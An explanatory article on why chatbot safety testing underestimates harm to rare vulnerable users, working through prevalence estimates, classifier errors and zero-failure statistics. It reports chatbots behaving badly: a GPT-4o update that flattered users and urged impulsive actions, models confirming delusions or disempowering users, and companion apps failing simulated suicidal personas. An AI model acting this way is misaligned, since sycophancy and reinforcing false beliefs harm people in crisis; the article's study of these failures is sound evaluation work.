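# Rare vulnerable users and the limits of chatbot safety testing

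## How can a harm that is rare per user be common overall?

A harm that is rare per user can be common overall because chatbots have so many users. People use them for everyday tasks such as drafting emails and explaining homework, and some turn to them while seriously unwell. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's users at 1.2 billion a week. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the same number for ChatGPT on stage that day. At that size, a problem that affects one user in a thousand affects more than a million people.

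A careless answer does most users little harm. A vulnerable user is someone whose condition or age makes them more likely than most to be harmed by a given response. Companies test each new model (the trained system that writes a chatbot's answers) before release, but critics argue that these tests cannot estimate how often the model will fail vulnerable users.

Their claim is partly about sample size and partly about which users testers choose to simulate. If fewer than one user in a thousand is in crisis, a modest sample of users or conversations contains almost none of them, though a larger sample would include more. Testers also often work from a test persona, a description of the user whom a human tester or a second model plays. If every persona describes a typical customer, the sample contains no vulnerable users however large it grows, and only different personas would add them.

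### The people in question

Three groups dominate the discussion: people in suicidal crisis, people with psychosis or mania, and minors.

A suicidal crisis is a period, often of hours or days, when thoughts of suicide become so pressing that a person may act on them. Clinicians distinguish suicidal ideation, or thinking about suicide, from planning and intent. Many more people think about suicide than ever plan it.

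A person with psychosis loses touch with what others take to be real. The Australian Psychological Society cites Psychosis Australia's definition of psychosis as "alterations of thinking, beliefs, feelings and emotions, motivation and perception". A person with psychosis may hear voices or have delusions, which are false beliefs held with complete conviction despite the evidence. For example, they may believe that passing aircraft are putting thoughts into their head. Mania is a period of abnormally high energy and abnormally high or irritable mood, usually lasting days or weeks. A person with mania may sleep very little, talk very fast, feel capable of anything and take risks they would normally avoid. Severe mania can include delusions.

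These conditions change how a response affects the user. Agreement that flatters someone with a weak business idea could confirm another person's delusion. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper by psychiatrists and other researchers, proposes a feedback loop in which a chatbot's behavioural tendencies and a user's cognitive biases strengthen each other. On this account, the loop can entrench false beliefs, deepen the user's sense of a relationship with the chatbot and leave them more isolated. Two of the paper's clinicians report similar dynamics among their own patients in Britain with emerging psychosis and mania.

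Minors are vulnerable because of their age, even without a diagnosis. OpenAI began rolling out a separate mode, ChatGPT for Teens, in August 2026. It turns on when account information or the company's estimate indicates that the user is under 18, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Minors may not be rare among users, so the complaint about size fits them less well than the complaint about choice. The groups also overlap, since a sixteen-year-old can be in suicidal crisis.

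### From users to people harmed

A simple multiplication connects a rare failure to a large number of people:

people harmed = users × share who are vulnerable × share of those who bring the matter to the chatbot × conditional failure rate × chance that a failure does harm

The conditional failure rate is the share of conversations with a given kind of user in which the model responds badly. Each share in the formula applies only to the people who remain after the previous step, so multiplying the shares does not assume that they are independent. Each one must be measured among the right people, however, which rules out using a failure rate from conversations with calm, healthy testers.

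People can bring a mental health problem to a chatbot without asking for help. Surveys do cover deliberate requests. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, in which 13.1% consulted generative AI for mental health advice. Among those aged 18 to 21, the figure was 22.2%. But many troubled conversations start in other ways. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that collects chat logs from people with AI-related delusions, told Mills Rodrigo that only about 5% of the conversations in its collection that ended in delusion or psychosis had started with a search for therapy. People choose whether to submit their logs, so the 5% may not hold for users in general, but it is still a reason to count more than requests for advice in this factor.

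For psychosis and mania, OpenAI has published a number that covers both vulnerability and disclosure. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI drew the estimate from conversations, so a person with psychosis who asks only for recipes does not count. With 1.2 billion weekly users the calculation runs as follows:

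1,200,000,000 × 0.0007 = 840,000 people a week

840,000 × 0.01 = 8,400 people a week who receive a failed response

The 1% in the second line is an invented conditional failure rate, used only to illustrate the method. The 0.07% is OpenAI's estimate from October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. The calculation assumes that this share stayed the same while the number of weekly users grew by half. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed.

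Gizmodo calculated at the time that the same share of the 2025 audience came to about 560,000 people. OpenAI had described such conversations as "extremely rare", while the technology newsletter Platformer called the totals "disturbingly large in absolute terms". The two descriptions are consistent because OpenAI was talking about a share and Platformer about a count. Altman has made a similar point in the company's defence. Futurism's *Going on the Record* reports that he replied to criticism from Elon Musk by writing that almost a billion people used ChatGPT and that some of them might be "in very fragile mental states".

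The tail rate is the rate of a failure across all users when the failure occurs almost only in a very small group. Here it is 0.07% times 1%, or 0.0007%, which is seven users in a million each week. The overall success rate would therefore be 99.9993%, which most dashboards would round to 100%.

The 8,400 figure is uncertain because it is proportional to the conditional failure rate, and published rates vary widely. OpenAI says its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Raising the failure rate from 1% to 14% would multiply the figure by fourteen.

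Companion apps, which offer a character to befriend or confide in, look much worse. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested Replika and three Character.AI characters with personas at two stages of suicidal crisis. At the ideation stage, 30% to 100% of trials contained at least five red-flag instances, depending on the persona and the app. At the planning stage, the range was 70% to 100%. Among general-purpose chatbots, xAI's Grok reached 100% for every persona at the planning stage, while Gemini, GPT and Claude had lower rates. Each combination of persona, app and stage had only ten trials, so the individual percentages are coarse, but the products still differ far too much for one failure rate to describe them all.

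The estimate also depends on whether failures are counted per person or per response. The running example treats 1% as the chance that a person gets at least one bad response in a week, whereas OpenAI's 99% refers to single responses. If a model fails in 1% of responses, independently each time, someone who receives twenty responses has about an 18% chance of at least one failure, and the estimate rises from 8,400 people to roughly 150,000. Failures probably cluster in the same conversations, which would lower that number, but we can't estimate by how much without data on whole conversations.

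A failed response also does not always harm the user. If one failure in a hundred did lasting harm, the example would yield 84 people harmed each week, and if one in a thousand did, about eight. Both fractions are invented, like the 1%, and researchers dispute how far chatbots cause the crises in which they appear. The formula also leaves out benefits. *Technological folie à deux* notes that some users describe benefits, including reduced suicidal ideation, and a full account would weigh the people helped against those harmed.

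| Factor | Running example | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1.2 billion a week | The company, from its records |
| Share who are vulnerable, and share of those who bring the matter to the chatbot | 0.07% for the two together | Survey researchers; the company, from real conversations |
| Conditional failure rate | 1% (invented) | Testers before release, if they play the right users; the company after release |
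| Chance that a failure does harm | No value | Researchers who follow users over time |

Tests before release can measure only the conditional failure rate. Testers can simulate a user with mania, but they cannot learn from this how many such people will use the model or what will happen to them afterwards.

### Weekly counts and yearly counts

The 0.07% figure is a prevalence, which is the share of users or messages that show a condition in a stated period. A prevalence means little without its period and unit. For example, OpenAI estimates that the same signs appear in 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages.

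Psychosis and mania often last for weeks or return, so many of the people who show signs in one week show them again in the next. Multiplying the weekly figure of 840,000 by 52 would therefore count many people more than once. The yearly total lies between 840,000, if exactly the same people showed signs every week, and 43.7 million, if nobody showed signs in more than one week. The weekly figure alone is not enough to work out where in that range the total falls. If the average affected person showed signs in ten weeks of the year, for instance, it would be about 4.4 million.

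In the example, 8,400 users a week adds up to about 437,000 cases a year, where a case is one person having at least one failed response in a given week. The number of people affected could be lower, because the same user could account for several cases.

Audience sizes also need care, because companies report them over different periods. In June 2026 OpenAI was still giving a monthly figure, one billion users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Google reports a billion monthly users for its Gemini app and Meta reports more than a billion for Meta AI, but TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* cautions against comparing those figures with ChatGPT's weekly one. Multiplying Gemini's monthly audience by ChatGPT's weekly rate of 0.07% would mix two periods and two sets of users.

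### How companies test a chatbot before release

An update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), which lists the checks the update had gone through.

OpenAI began with offline evaluations, tests on prepared or simulated conversations, which at that time covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Its experts then talked to the model in sessions they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to do harm, but also included questions about suicide and health. For its most advanced models, OpenAI added red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Finally,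 it ran a small A/B test, in which it gave some real users the new model and compared the results with the old one using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

The model did well in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model anyway. The company completed the rollout on April 25, recognised the problem within two days and began a full rollback on April 28.

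Both parts of the critics' claim apply to a process like this. OpenAI did not publish the size of its A/B test, but suppose it included 100,000 users. About 70 of them (0.07%) would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and at a 1% failure rate, fewer than one of those 70 would receive a failed response on average. User ratings would not help much either, because, as OpenAI concedes, they can favour agreeable answers.

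Prepared tests can include just as few of these cases. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for testing models, contains 332 about mental health, according to *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026). About fifteen of those (4.5%) involve suicidal crisis, and about three (0.9%) involve psychosis. A model could mishandle all three psychosis conversations with little effect on its overall score.

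The most direct evidence that the choice of persona matters comes from a control experiment in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026). The researchers simulated users with conditions such as depression, mania and psychosis, and then a psychologically healthy adult who approached the same chatbots with the same six kinds of intent. An automated judge scored the chatbots' behaviour as significantly less concerning with the healthy adult. Testers who play only healthy adults will therefore tend to underestimate the failure rate for other users, and repeating the test will not correct that bias.

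In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new evaluations that simulate long conversations. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, published an evaluation of more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. Such a test doesn't need a huge sample to find vulnerable users, because every simulated user is vulnerable. If a model fails ten of a thousand simulated users with psychosis, the tester can estimate its failure rate among such users without knowing how common psychosis is.

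However, such a test cannot measure prevalence. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open set of test conversations that the company built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Emergencies make up 28.3% of the 1,215 synthetic conversations, and the developers warn that the mix of topics does not reflect how often each topic arises in ChatGPT, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports.

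A failure rate measured in testing may not apply to real users. In October 2025 OpenAI scored its updated GPT-5 as 92% compliant on more than 1,000 challenging mental health conversations, which it had chosen because they were highly likely to make a model fail. Applying the remaining 8% to 840,000 people would therefore give a meaningless figure of 67,200 failures a week.

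## How many chatbot users are in crisis, and how is that known?

Companies estimate how many of their users are in crisis by running a classifier on real users' conversations with their chatbots. A classifier is a model that labels conversations, for example as showing signs of suicidal intent. This method needs no survey and can cover millions of conversations. But the estimate depends on what the company sets the classifier to detect and how often the classifier is wrong. When a condition is rare, either can change the estimate severalfold. The main published figures come from OpenAI, in October 2025, and from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, in January 2026.

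### OpenAI's estimates

For each of three conditions, OpenAI published one rate as a share of weekly active users and another as a share of messages.

| Condition | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users, out of 1.2 billion a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts ideation and implicit signs) | 1.8 million |
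| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

The last column applies 2025 rates to the 2026 audience. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* used the audience at the time, 800 million, and estimated 1.2 million people in each of the two larger groups.

OpenAI defines the conditions in guides it calls taxonomies, which describe what each kind of sensitive conversation looks like and which responses the company does and doesn't want from the model. The mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania as well as weaker signals, such as an isolated delusion. The published 0.07% refers only to possible emergencies, so it may well exclude a person with an isolated delusion and no other symptoms. OpenAI gives no separate rate for depression because its work on suicide already addressed the most acute form. The taxonomy for emotional reliance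 is meant to distinguish healthy use from attachment that interferes with a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

The 0.15% figure is the share of users who have a conversation that includes explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The 0.05% figure is a share of messages, and its criteria are broader, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. A message hinting that life feels pointless could therefore be included in the second figure even if its sender is not included in the first. OpenAI did not give the share of users who express suicidal thoughts of any kind, but it is probably well above 0.15%, since many more people think about suicide than plan it.

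News reports tend to state this definition loosely. NPR (2026) describes the group as more than a million weekly users who "discuss suicide and self-harm". But the 0.15% figure is meant to exclude the many people who discuss suicide without being at risk, such as students writing essays and relatives of someone who has died.

The three groups also overlap. OpenAI notes that some users show signs of more than one risk, such as self-harm and emotional reliance together. It did not publish the size of the overlap, so the number of people who show at least one of these signs could be anywhere from 1.8 million to 4.4 million out of 1.2 billion. The total is 1.8 million (0.15%) if one of the larger groups contains everyone in the other two, and 4.4 million (0.37%, the sum of the three rates) if nobody belongs to more than one group.

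### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic's figures come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of disempowerment, which is a different problem but affects some of the same users. The paper defines a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leads the user towards false beliefs, value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or actions that conflict with their own values. Sharma led the project, and the paper lists both him and McCain as affiliated with Anthropic.

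Researchers took a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which models process the transcripts and researchers see only aggregate results. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these and wrote a short description of the relevant behaviour. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group for the researchers to read.

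The possible ratings are none, mild, moderate and severe. Reality distortion is rated mild if the chatbot lets a mistaken statistic pass, moderate if it validates a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion or presents fabricated information. Similar scales cover value judgements and actions. The researchers also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, including the user's vulnerability. Vulnerability is severe when a person's ability to cope or make decisions is badly compromised, for example by an acute crisis or imminent danger.

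Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds of severe distortion were less common, but each appeared in at least one conversation in 10,000. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues project about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

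The projection assumes that the other chatbot's users behave like Claude's. The authors expect rates to vary substantially between providers, and their breakdown by subject shows one reason. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe distortion potential of any kind. The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot with fewer programmers among its users would probably have a higher overall rate, even if it handled every subject exactly as Claude does.

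A severe rating describes a conversation's potential effect on a user's beliefs, and it depends partly on the chatbot's replies. The researchers looked separately for evidence of actual effects, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018%. In one group of about 50 conversations, users came to believe in conspiracies or other distorted accounts of reality. Some of them ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. The researchers think both rates are probably lower bounds, because a person who later regrets following a chatbot's advice has little reason to return and say so.

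Severe vulnerability is also a wider category than OpenAI's suicide group, so the 300,000 figure is not a count of suicidal users. The summaries describe bereavement, domestic abuse, homelessness and financial collapse, often several at once, and suicidal thoughts in some cases. Most of the 31,222 conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability had no explicit sign of self-harm.

User ratings are a poor way to find such conversations. In a second dataset, of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those where the user had adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average only where people had acted on the chatbot's advice or judgement and showed signs of regret, so a company that waited for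 complaints would miss the users who remained convinced.

### Users, conversations and messages

Anthropic's one in 300 and OpenAI's 0.15% are based on different definitions and count different things, so they don't show that Claude has twice the share of users in crisis. OpenAI counts a person once if anything they write in a week shows the signs. Sharma and colleagues count conversations, and they examined each one without linking it to others from the same person.

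Suppose that three of a chatbot's thousand users are in crisis and that everyone has ten conversations a week. If each of the three mentions the crisis in just one conversation, the rate is 0.3% of users and 0.03% of conversations. If the three instead have fifty conversations each that week, all about the crisis, the rate is still 0.3% of users but rises to about 1.5% of conversations. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how many conversations vulnerable users have and how many of those show signs of crisis, and neither company has published that.

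Counting by message changes the weights again. The severe groups in Anthropic's study often contain conversations of 30 to 200 exchanges. A count of messages would give these conversations far more weight than a count of conversations, which treats each one the same as a single question about a recipe.

OpenAI's user and message figures allow a rough estimate of how often signs of psychosis or mania appear in the messages of users who show them. If these users send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows the signs (0.01% of messages divided by 0.07% of users). If they send twice as many, about one in fourteen does. Rounding makes both results imprecise, since a published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%. The same calculation does not work for suicide, because the user and message figures are defined differently.

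The low share matters to safety testers because most of what a person in crisis types may look ordinary. A model that assesses each message separately would then have little evidence of the crisis for much of the conversation.

### What classifier errors do to a small percentage

A classifier can miss people who are in crisis and flag people who are not. Its sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of people in crisis whom it flags. Its specificity is the share of people not in crisis whom it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged people who are in crisis, and it depends on how common crises are as well as on the classifier.

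Suppose that 0.15% of users really do express suicidal planning or intent, and that a classifier has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Both values are invented, and they would be respectable for a medical test. Among a million users, the result is as follows:

- 1,500 users show the signs. The classifier flags 1,425 of them and misses 75.
- 998,500 users do not. The classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, which is 9,985 people.

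The classifier flags 11,410 people, or 1.14% of users, and only about one flag in eight is correct. A company that reported the raw flag rate would overstate the problem more than sevenfold. False flags outnumber true ones because the group without signs is so much larger. OpenAI points out in a footnote that the same can happen in medicine, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

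If the error rates are known, a standard correction removes their effect. The flag rate is the sum of the true and the false flags:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flag rate − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity − (1 − specificity))

With the numbers above, this is (0.01141 − 0.01) ÷ (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.0015, which is the 0.15% that the example started from.

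The corrected estimate depends on the accuracy of the error rates used to calculate it. If the company observes the same 1.14% flag rate but believes that its classifier has a specificity of 99.1%, the corrected estimate becomes (0.01141 − 0.009) ÷ (0.95 − 0.009), or about 0.26%. Changing the assumed specificity by a tenth of a percentage point adds more than a million people to the estimate.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence | Users, out of 1.2 billion |
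|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 0.04% | about 0.5 million |
| 99.0% | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| 99.1% | 0.26% | about 3.1 million |
| 99.2% | 0.36% | about 4.3 million |

At 98.8% specificity, the formula gives a negative number because the expected false flags would exceed all the flags observed. Sensitivity matters much less. If the classifier caught only 80% of real cases instead of 95%, the corrected estimate would rise from 0.15% to 0.18%.

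Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a point is hard. A company could run the classifier on 10,000 users it knows show none of the signs and count the false flags. At 99% specificity, it would expect about 100, but chance alone could easily make that 80 or 120. The measured specificity could then be anywhere from 98.8% to 99.2%, a wider range than the table covers.

A more efficient method is to have clinicians read a sample of the flagged conversations. If they read those of 1,000 flagged users and judged 125 of the flags correct, precision would be 12.5%, give or take about two points. Multiplying precision by the flag rate puts the share of users whom the classifier correctly detects between roughly 0.12% and 0.17%. This leaves out the people the classifier missed. In the example, they are only about one in 13,000 unflagged users, so finding them would take an enormous amount of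 reading. The reading also intrudes on users' privacy, as these are some of the most personal conversations on the service.

Clinicians are an imperfect standard too. When OpenAI's experts judged whether a model's response was desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Recognising a crisis is a different task, but this disagreement is still a reason not to treat any single label as the truth.

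### Applying this to the published figures

OpenAI explains that it has to accept some false positives in order to detect a useful share of real cases. It does not give the precision or recall of its classifiers, nor does it explain whether the published rates are raw flag rates or corrected ones. The difference could be large. In terms of precision and recall, the correction is:

prevalence = flag rate × precision ÷ recall

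If 0.15% were a raw flag rate, a precision of 50% and a recall of 75% would make the true rate 0.10%, or 1.2 million people. A precision of 80% and a recall of 40% would make it 0.30%, or 3.6 million. These four values are invented, but none is implausible for a task this difficult. The raw rate would be right only if the number of false flags equaled the number of missed cases. If the precision and recall were published, anyone could correct the raw rate.

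False flags can also accumulate over a week. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000 and each user sends 50 messages a week, about 0.05% of all users would be flagged by mistake, assuming that errors are random and one flagged message is enough to count a person. Those mistakes would account for most of a weekly user rate of 0.07%, but only about a tenth of a message rate of 0.01%. A rate per user can therefore be much less reliable than the rate per message from the same classifier. OpenAI has not described how it derives its user counts from messages, and it may well require more than one sign.

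Anthropic's study is easier to check, because Sharma and colleagues published their instructions to the classifier and tested it against human judgement. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 cases and came within one level in 96%. The test conversations were all in English and came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, with extra cases that an earlier classifier had rated severe.

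This is reasonable evidence that the model can apply the scales, but it doesn't establish how often the model wrongly rates a conversation as severe. If that happened in 0.1% of ordinary conversations, a sample of fifty would contain 0.05 errors on average, and at 1% it would contain half an error. A test of that size would usually find none in either case. Yet at the 1% rate, the model would wrongly rate as severe about 1,100 of the 110,233 conversations that passed the first screening, which is roughly the total number of severe reality distortion cases the study reports. Accepting ratings "within one level" is also too lenient for measuring this error, because a moderate conversation that the model rates as severe passes as a near match but still adds to the severe count reported in headlines.

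The results contain some visible errors. Some users were rated as treating the chatbot as an authority when they were doing the reverse and demanding that Claude call them "Master". One group rated as moderately vulnerable consisted of people writing fiction about characters with suicidal thoughts, and the summary doesn't show how personal the theme was for them. Other errors lower the counts. A small model screened the conversations first, and in a check on 5,000 of them, it discarded about 12% of those that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. It missed severe cases less often than mild ones.

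With 1.5 million conversations, chance alone would move the 0.076% estimate by only about 0.004 percentage points in either direction. The error bars in *Who's in Charge?* cover only that kind of uncertainty, so they make the estimates look more certain than they are. The paper acknowledges this and cautions against reading its results as high-precision estimates.

A company may also use a classifier to trigger help for a user. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that alerts a person chosen by the user when ChatGPT detects a serious safety risk. When a classifier is used only to count users in crisis, false flags do no harm as long as the company knows how many there are. But in an alert system, a precision of one in eight would mean that seven out of eight messages to the chosen contact were mistaken. The company would have to set a stricter threshold and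 accept more missed cases, so the number of alerts would be a poor guide to the number of people in crisis, even if OpenAI published it. So far OpenAI has not said how many people use the feature, and a spokesperson told NPR only that it had seen "good adoption".

### Outside checks and data over time

Critics object that the public has to take these numbers on trust. Outside clinicians reviewed OpenAI's definitions, wrote examples of good answers and rated the chatbot's responses. But OpenAI describes no outside audit of the prevalence estimates, and it published them without a sample size or a margin of error.

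Steven Adler, who led safety research projects and products at OpenAI until late 2024, has called for companies to disclose more. Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, quotes him in *About Chatbot Psychosis* as saying that companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". Raicu points to the subtitle of OpenAI's announcement, which highlights a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fall short. The prevalence figures fit Adler's description less well, since they led to unfavourable headlines about more than a million suicidal users. His point applies better to later disclosures, because a company that publishes voluntarily can stop when the numbers get worse.

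OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially because the conversations are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can significantly affect the numbers. This is a sound reason to distrust the second digit of 0.15%, but a weaker one for leaving out the error rates, which would let readers judge how far the number might move.

When the estimates appeared, Casey Newton of Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release updated data within six months to a year, so that readers could see whether changes to the model had made the problems less common. No later prevalence estimate from OpenAI has come to light, nor has a comparable one from Google, Meta, Character.AI or xAI, though one may exist. NPR was still using the 2025 figures in September 2026. OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, puts their average use at under 15 minutes a day and the share who chat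 for more than three hours without a break at under 2%, but The Indian Express's account of the report mentions no rate of crisis. The newer safety results that Digital Trends describes can't replace a prevalence estimate, because they come from simulated conversations.

A series of estimates over time would also be hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues tracked their measures in user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially for vulnerability, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They could not tell why. Users might have been in more distress, they might have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or a different set of people might have started to leave ratings. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new models, but it took place over several months, which suggests that the releases were not the whole explanation.

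At least that study applied the same classifier to the whole period. If a company improves its classifier between two estimates, part of any change will come from the new classifier, and OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones for this reason. A company can measure this effect by running both classifiers on the same week of conversations and publishing both results. The difference would show how much of a later rise or fall came from the change of classifier.

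## What does a test with few or no failures rule out?

A test without failures rules out only failure rates high enough that the test would very probably have found at least one failure. More independent trials allow a test to rule out lower rates. Even if a test on a thousand randomly chosen users finds no failures, a failure could still affect millions of people a week.

### The chance of seeing no case

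Suppose that a failure affects a share p of users in a given week. A user whom the tester picks at random has a probability of 1 − p of escaping it. If the users are independent, so that the result for one doesn't help to predict the result for another, these probabilities multiply:

chance of no case among n users = (1 − p)^n

The same formula gives the chance that a sample contains nobody from a small group. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07% for signs of psychosis or mania, the chance that nobody in a random sample of 1,000 users shows them is 0.9993^1,000, or about 50%. A tester would need about 4,300 users for a 95% chance of including at least one user who does.

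Seeing a failure takes a much larger sample. In the running example the model fails 1% of these users, which is seven in a million across all users. A test on 1,000 random users would then have a 99.3% chance of finding nothing wrong. Even if the model failed every person in the group, the test would come out clean half the time. For a 95% chance of at least one failure at seven in a million, the tester needs:

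n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.000007) ≈ 430,000 users

### The rule of three

After a clean test, the tester knows n and wants to know which values of p are still plausible. The usual convention is to find the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If none of n patients suffers a complication, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the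 true risk could still have been as high as four in 1,000 or twelve in 100.

The same rule applies to AI tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A model that passes all 520 could still fail 0.57% of such prompts, or one in 174.

If a test of 1,000 randomly chosen users finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 0.3%, which is 3.6 million people out of 1.2 billion. That is more than four times the 840,000 who show signs of psychosis or mania, so the test sets no useful limit on how often the model fails these users.

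A few failures raise the limit, but by less than one might expect:

| Failures among 1,000 random users | Upper 95% limit | People, out of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 3.6 million |
| 1 | 0.47% | 5.7 million |
| 2 | 0.63% | 7.5 million |
| 5 | 1.05% | 12.6 million |

The textbook margin of error can't replace this calculation because it depends on the observed failure rate. With no failures, it comes out as plus or minus zero, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. When failures are rare, it is also unreliable in much larger tests.

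The upper limit isn't a best guess either, so a clean test doesn't mean that 3.6 million people are probably receiving failed responses. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can backfire when people use them in later calculations or decisions, and recommends starting from what is already known about the risk. Supposedly neutral starting assumptions don't solve the problem, because there are several and they give different estimates. If every failure rate from 0% to 100% counts as equally likely before the test, a clean result for 1,000 users gives an average estimate of 0.1%, or 1.2 million people. Another common starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives half that. Prior knowledge helps more in this case. If the failure occurs only among people with signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's estimate of their number is right, at most 840,000 people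 can be affected.

Tests that find no failures are also a poor basis for comparing models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examined models before and after fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular purpose. A sample of 2,000 responses per model typically contained no failures. This showed that both versions had low failure rates, but not whether fine-tuning had made failures rarer.

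### Many messages from a few people

The formula assumes independent trials, but test reports often count units that aren't independent. Suppose 1,000 users send 20 messages each and the model answers all 20,000 well. Dividing three by 20,000 gives a limit of 0.015%, which seems twenty times better than the 0.3% from counting users. But the sample contains only 1,000 people, and there is still a 50% chance that none of them shows signs of psychosis or mania, however much they write.

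Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes the standard correction, which comes from Kish's work on survey sampling:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of messages ÷ design effect

Here m is the number of messages per user, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results are for messages from the same user. At ρ = 0, they are no more alike than results for messages from different users. At ρ = 1, all of a user's messages give the same result, so testing more than one adds no information.

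| ρ | Effective sample size of 20,000 messages | Upper 95% limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | about 6,900 | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | about 1,900 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

The limits in the middle rows are approximate. Kaur recommends fitting a statistical model of the dependence instead of putting an effective sample size into a formula meant for independent trials. The direction of the error is still certain, because clustering always makes a clean result more likely at a given failure rate.

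Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that accounting for clusters of related questions could more than triple the standard error of a test score. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so tripling one is equivalent to losing eight-ninths of the sample.

Safety failures also cluster by prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt three times on each model. All three responses were acceptable in 81.7% of prompt-model combinations, while several prompts produced a failure every time. A small number of combinations accounted for most of the failures. Repeating a prompt therefore helps testers learn how reliably a model handles that prompt, but tells them little about how it handles others.

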